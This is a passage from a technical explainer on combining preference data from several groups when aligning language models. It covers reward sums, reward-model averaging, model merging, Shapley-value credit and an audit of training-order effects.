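Tamine and colleagues found that such sums, with every weight set to 1, gave results close to those of staged training. A developer who uses a sum has to write the weights down. Weights that add up to 1 also avoid the compounding that turned three groups' 60% preferences into 77%.

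The method works well for ranking a given list of responses. Writing new text this way takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to run the original model and every group's model at each word.

Averaging the models' internal weights is cheaper to use because it leaves a single model. In a linear model, this averages the groups' scores, but in a real network it does so only approximately. Lou and colleagues averaged two reward models whose training data often conflicted:

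| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 67.1% | 37.1% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 35.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of the two | 51.2% | 48.2% |

Each original model did worse than chance on the other's pairs, so the two were close to opposites, and averaging them should give an accuracy near 50%. This would explain the averaged model's accuracy, which the paper regards as poor. The preferences of two opposing groups would probably cancel out in the same way, which treats the groups equally but gives neither what it wants.

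Merging models removes the training order but can still favour one dataset. When Lou and colleagues merged a helpful language model with a harmless one, the result strongly favoured harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a simpler pattern to learn. Merging can also do worse on both datasets than training on them in sequence. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a merged model was harmless 56.3% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 63.3%, and staged DPO with harmlessness first did better on both measures. A merging method called KnOTS, which first aligns the two models' weight changes, reached 85.5% on harmlessness but only 59.7% on helpfulness.

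### What Shapley values measure

Tamine and colleagues used additivity to calculate Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each participant contributes to a joint result. The developer chooses some measure v of a model's quality. A group's Shapley value is the average, over every order in which the groups could join, of

v(earlier groups and this group) − v(earlier groups)

Suppose v is the probability of A in the running example, and the sum rule holds. The majority raises that probability from 0.33 to 0.57 if it joins first, and from 0.08 to 0.21 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two increases, 0.19. The minority's Shapley value is −0.31. The two values add up to −0.12, which is the total change from 0.33 to 0.21.

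Averaging over orders only divides credit for a result among the datasets. It doesn't change the final model, so it doesn't make training fairer. The values also depend on how v measures quality. If a developer measures quality on the majority's test data, the minority's data could get a negative value, and dropping every dataset with a negative value would then remove the minority.

If order affects the final model, v for a set of groups isn't well defined until the developer chooses an order for that set. The calculation is simplest when the sum rule holds, but in that case order has no effect to correct.

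### A practical audit

With two groups, a developer can check whether order matters by training in both orders and testing each final model on data that neither stage used. Repeating each order with several random seeds shows whether each group's results differ more between orders than between repeats of the same order.

Three seeds per order may not be enough to detect a position effect. If repeat runs in the same order typically differ from their average by 1 point, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.8 points with three runs per order. An effect of 1.3 points, the average across Bhandari and colleagues' eight objectives, would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Twelve runs per order would halve the standard error.

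A developer with five groups doesn't need to test all 120 possible orders. They can start with one order and repeatedly move the first group to the end, which gives five orders that put each group in each position once. The groups mostly keep the same neighbours in these orders, so also running the five reversed orders would help separate the effect of a group's position from the effect of the group just before it.

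The audit should report results for each group, because an average can stay the same while two groups switch ranks, as the two objectives did in Lin and colleagues' tests. It should also report how well the model fits each group in every order and the results of training on that group alone, since a model can fit a group equally badly in every order.

Running the audit on a small model would save money, but the results may not carry over to a larger one. When Lou and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using staged DPO, the larger model overfitted to the last objective and gave extremely simple, harmless answers.

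The developer should then publish the order, the size of each group's dataset and how the groups were defined. Readers also need the reference policy, β, learning rate and number of steps for each stage, along with any mixing share, replay share, protection strength or merging weight.
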